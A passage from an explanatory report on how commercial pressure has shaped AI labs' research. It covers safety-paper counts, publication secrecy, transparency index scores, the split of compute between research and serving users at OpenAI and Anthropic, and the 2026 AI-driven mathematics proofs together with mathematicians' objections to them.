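The medians are more reliable, but they don't show that company money makes a paper more influential, since companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known. A company's own scientists also have little reason to thank their employer for funding, so the method probably captures mainly university work that companies support. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover how research changed after the labs turned to products.

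### Which safety questions companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cover more of that later period. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They split credit for each joint paper among the institutions involved.

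Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. An earlier count by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, published in 2024, had covered safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but only technical work on models before release. Strauss and colleagues reused part of that dataset and added research on what happens once people are using a product.

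Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and false answers. They call this severe neglect, but the share was only 6% at universities, which had no products to protect.

Medical settings came up in 53 university papers (1.5% of the universities' output) and nine company papers (0.6% of the companies'). Misinformation shows a similar gap. But accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, made up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers. Commercial pressure would produce roughly this pattern, because customers notice a wrong answer and may cancel, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, though, with only 24 company papers on accuracy in more than five years.

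Safety research as a whole made up about 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities'. Some of that work also improved products. Alignment methods, for example, helped turn raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions, so a count of papers cannot show whether a lab's purpose was safety or a better product.

The sample has other weaknesses. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the company papers, so the figures for "companies" largely describe one lab. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's own website, and they missed one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, which has about 13,000 citations. Their medical search used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would normally miss work on proteins or drug design, which is much of what DeepMind does in medicine.

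The medical figures are also out of date. Since the sample ended, OpenAI has published HealthBench, helped to run the trial in Kenyan clinics and begun selling health products. In this case commercial interest seems to have increased research on a neglected subject, but a company entering a market has most reason to study questions that will help it sell its products.

### Less research or more secrecy

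The number of papers a lab publishes depends on how much research it does and how much of that research it releases. If a lab goes from 100 papers a year to 50, it may have halved its research, or it may be doing as much as before and withholding half the results. DeepMind has tightened its publication rules, so secrecy is a plausible explanation for any fall in its paper count, but it also took on Gemini and may have cut back on other research as a result.

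Labs also don't become commercial at random. The first to build products may be those whose research was already closest to a product, or those running short of money. If so, some of the difference between commercial labs and other labs existed before any lab sold a product.

Economists handle this second problem with a method called difference-in-differences. A researcher would pick a change with a known date, such as Google's merger of its two AI labs in 2023, and count papers for several years before and after it, both at the merged lab and at similar labs that had no such change. Suppose the merged lab fell from 100 papers a year to 60 while the others fell from 100 to 85. The estimated effect of the merger would be a loss of 25 papers a year, not 40, because the merged lab would probably have published 15 fewer anyway. The estimate is believable only if paper counts in the two groups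 followed parallel trends before the merger, so the researcher needs several earlier years to check.

The researcher would then have to repeat the comparison with figures that a lab cannot alter by withholding a paper, such as how many scientists and how much compute it assigns to open questions. If papers fell while these figures held steady, the lab had become more secretive, but if they all fell together, it was doing less research. The labs have these figures but do not publish them in a form that allows the comparison. An outsider could use rougher substitutes, such as tracking scientists' moves between companies and universities or checking how old a lab's results are when they appear.

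Comparison labs would also be hard to find, because almost every frontier lab turned towards products at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and universities were losing researchers to them. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024 at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, most steeply at DeepMind. The merger may have added to a general decline at DeepMind, but one year's change at a handful of institutions is too little evidence to establish that.

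*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main AI models, including where the training data came from, how much compute they used and how they tested for risks. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

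Part of that fall comes from how the index was put together. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

Comparing companies scored in both years avoids some of these problems, because they all faced the same new questions. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six, whereas OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's drop may partly reflect the lack of a company report, but that cannot explain the drops at OpenAI and Meta. The new questions may still have suited some companies better than others. Even so, Meta's drop is consistent with its retreat from open research. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta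 went from the highest score in 2023 to the lowest now.

But selling products does not always make a company secretive. The three highest scorers on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years, although it stopped disclosing the training compute and energy use it had reported in 2024. The index measures what companies disclose about their models, so a lab could score well and still publish little research.

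### Where the compute goes

One item on the index is how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release a model. This would reveal much about the company's priorities, but training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The best available substitute is the split of compute between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for users).

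Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used investor documents seen by journalists to estimate how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024 between training and research on one side and inference on the other. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only a rough estimate of half for training and research and half for inference.

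Anthropic's figures come from its Form S-1, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds some estimates. The R&D figures include Anthropic's own use of Claude because the filing does not report it separately.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
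| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly the same as R&D | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |

Research took up a smaller share of OpenAI's compute spending as ChatGPT grew, but Epoch AI projects that the amount spent on research compute still rose by about 80%. Whether research lost out depends on whether its share or the total amount matters more. A scientist at OpenAI probably had more chips to use in 2025 than in 2024, though the company as a whole had become more of a service business.

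OpenAI's accounts show a smaller change. TechSpot reports that R&D expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while the cost of revenue, which includes serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. R&D's share of the two combined fell from 75% to 72%. These figures also cover costs other than compute, such as salaries. OpenAI may also record the cost of serving people who don't pay under another heading, such as sales and marketing, for which *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) lists nearly $6 billion. Most of ChatGPT's users don't pay, so that could account for much of the discrepancy.

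At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute going to R&D rose between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even as revenue grew 14-fold. This is good evidence against a simple rule that a lab does less research as it sells more. However, Anthropic orders its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply, so a shortage may have held down the share used to serve customers. The company does not disclose how it decides the split. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, its compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half.

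A more basic limitation of both sets of figures is that R&D includes work on the next product. That work can't be isolated by subtracting the final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, because those runs are a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that the run for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even at the top of every range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024.

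Most of the rest went to experiments. Some explore open questions and others check that a planned product will train properly, but Epoch AI cannot tell them apart from outside. In early 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer said that foundational research still took up most of the company's compute. The division of compute makes this harder to accept, because if only about half went to R&D, nearly all of that half would have to count as foundational.

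For labs inside larger companies, even the total amount of computing power they use is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its machines between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other services.

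### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that commercial labs still study things they cannot sell. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two central ideas about which problems are hard for computers to solve. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

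None of these results is a product. The research also used compute that could have served paying customers, at least at Anthropic, which was already short of it. A company that judged every project by its sales in the next quarter would not have started this research.

The Navier–Stokes run was still small by OpenAI's standards. If each of the 10,000 agents had needed its own H100 chip, the run would have used about 0.6% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, for less than four days. This figure excludes failed attempts, staff time and the cost of developing the model. But a lab could do many such runs without giving up much product work.

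Mathematicians were questioning the companies' motives before most of these results appeared. In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, warning of the technology industry's growing influence on their field. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reports that the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found the companies' sudden interest "quite striking".

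A stronger objection followed on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and solving a problem is normally a sign that somebody does. A company that aims only at the solution can solve the problem without adding much understanding.

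The Riemann proof illustrates the worry, although it came later. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, which no person could read in full. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, so a proof can be shortened after its release, but this version is still far longer than a normal paper.

Some evidence supports the idea of a contest. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. Famous problems also attract attention when a company is raising money, as OpenAI was in September. Anthropic's Riemann proof came out the day after the company's shares began trading, but the timing doesn't establish a motive, since the proof may just have been ready. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October, more than it would need if it only wanted a few famous prizes.

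The medallists' complaint is about the effect on mathematics, and it can be right even if the companies are doing real research. DeepMind's work on Go, for example, was both a public contest and a scientific advance. Mathematics is also unusually useful to an AI company, which matters more for understanding a lab's priorities. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for correct reasoning without paying people to mark its work. They hope the same skills will help the model write software.

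The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that commercial labs work only on things they can sell directly. They are much weaker evidence against the complaint that longer-term research at OpenAI lost out to ChatGPT. Using a powerful model on an old problem takes days or weeks of compute and also advertises the model, but a scientist who thinks the whole approach behind the model is wrong may need years of compute, with nothing to show customers in the meantime.
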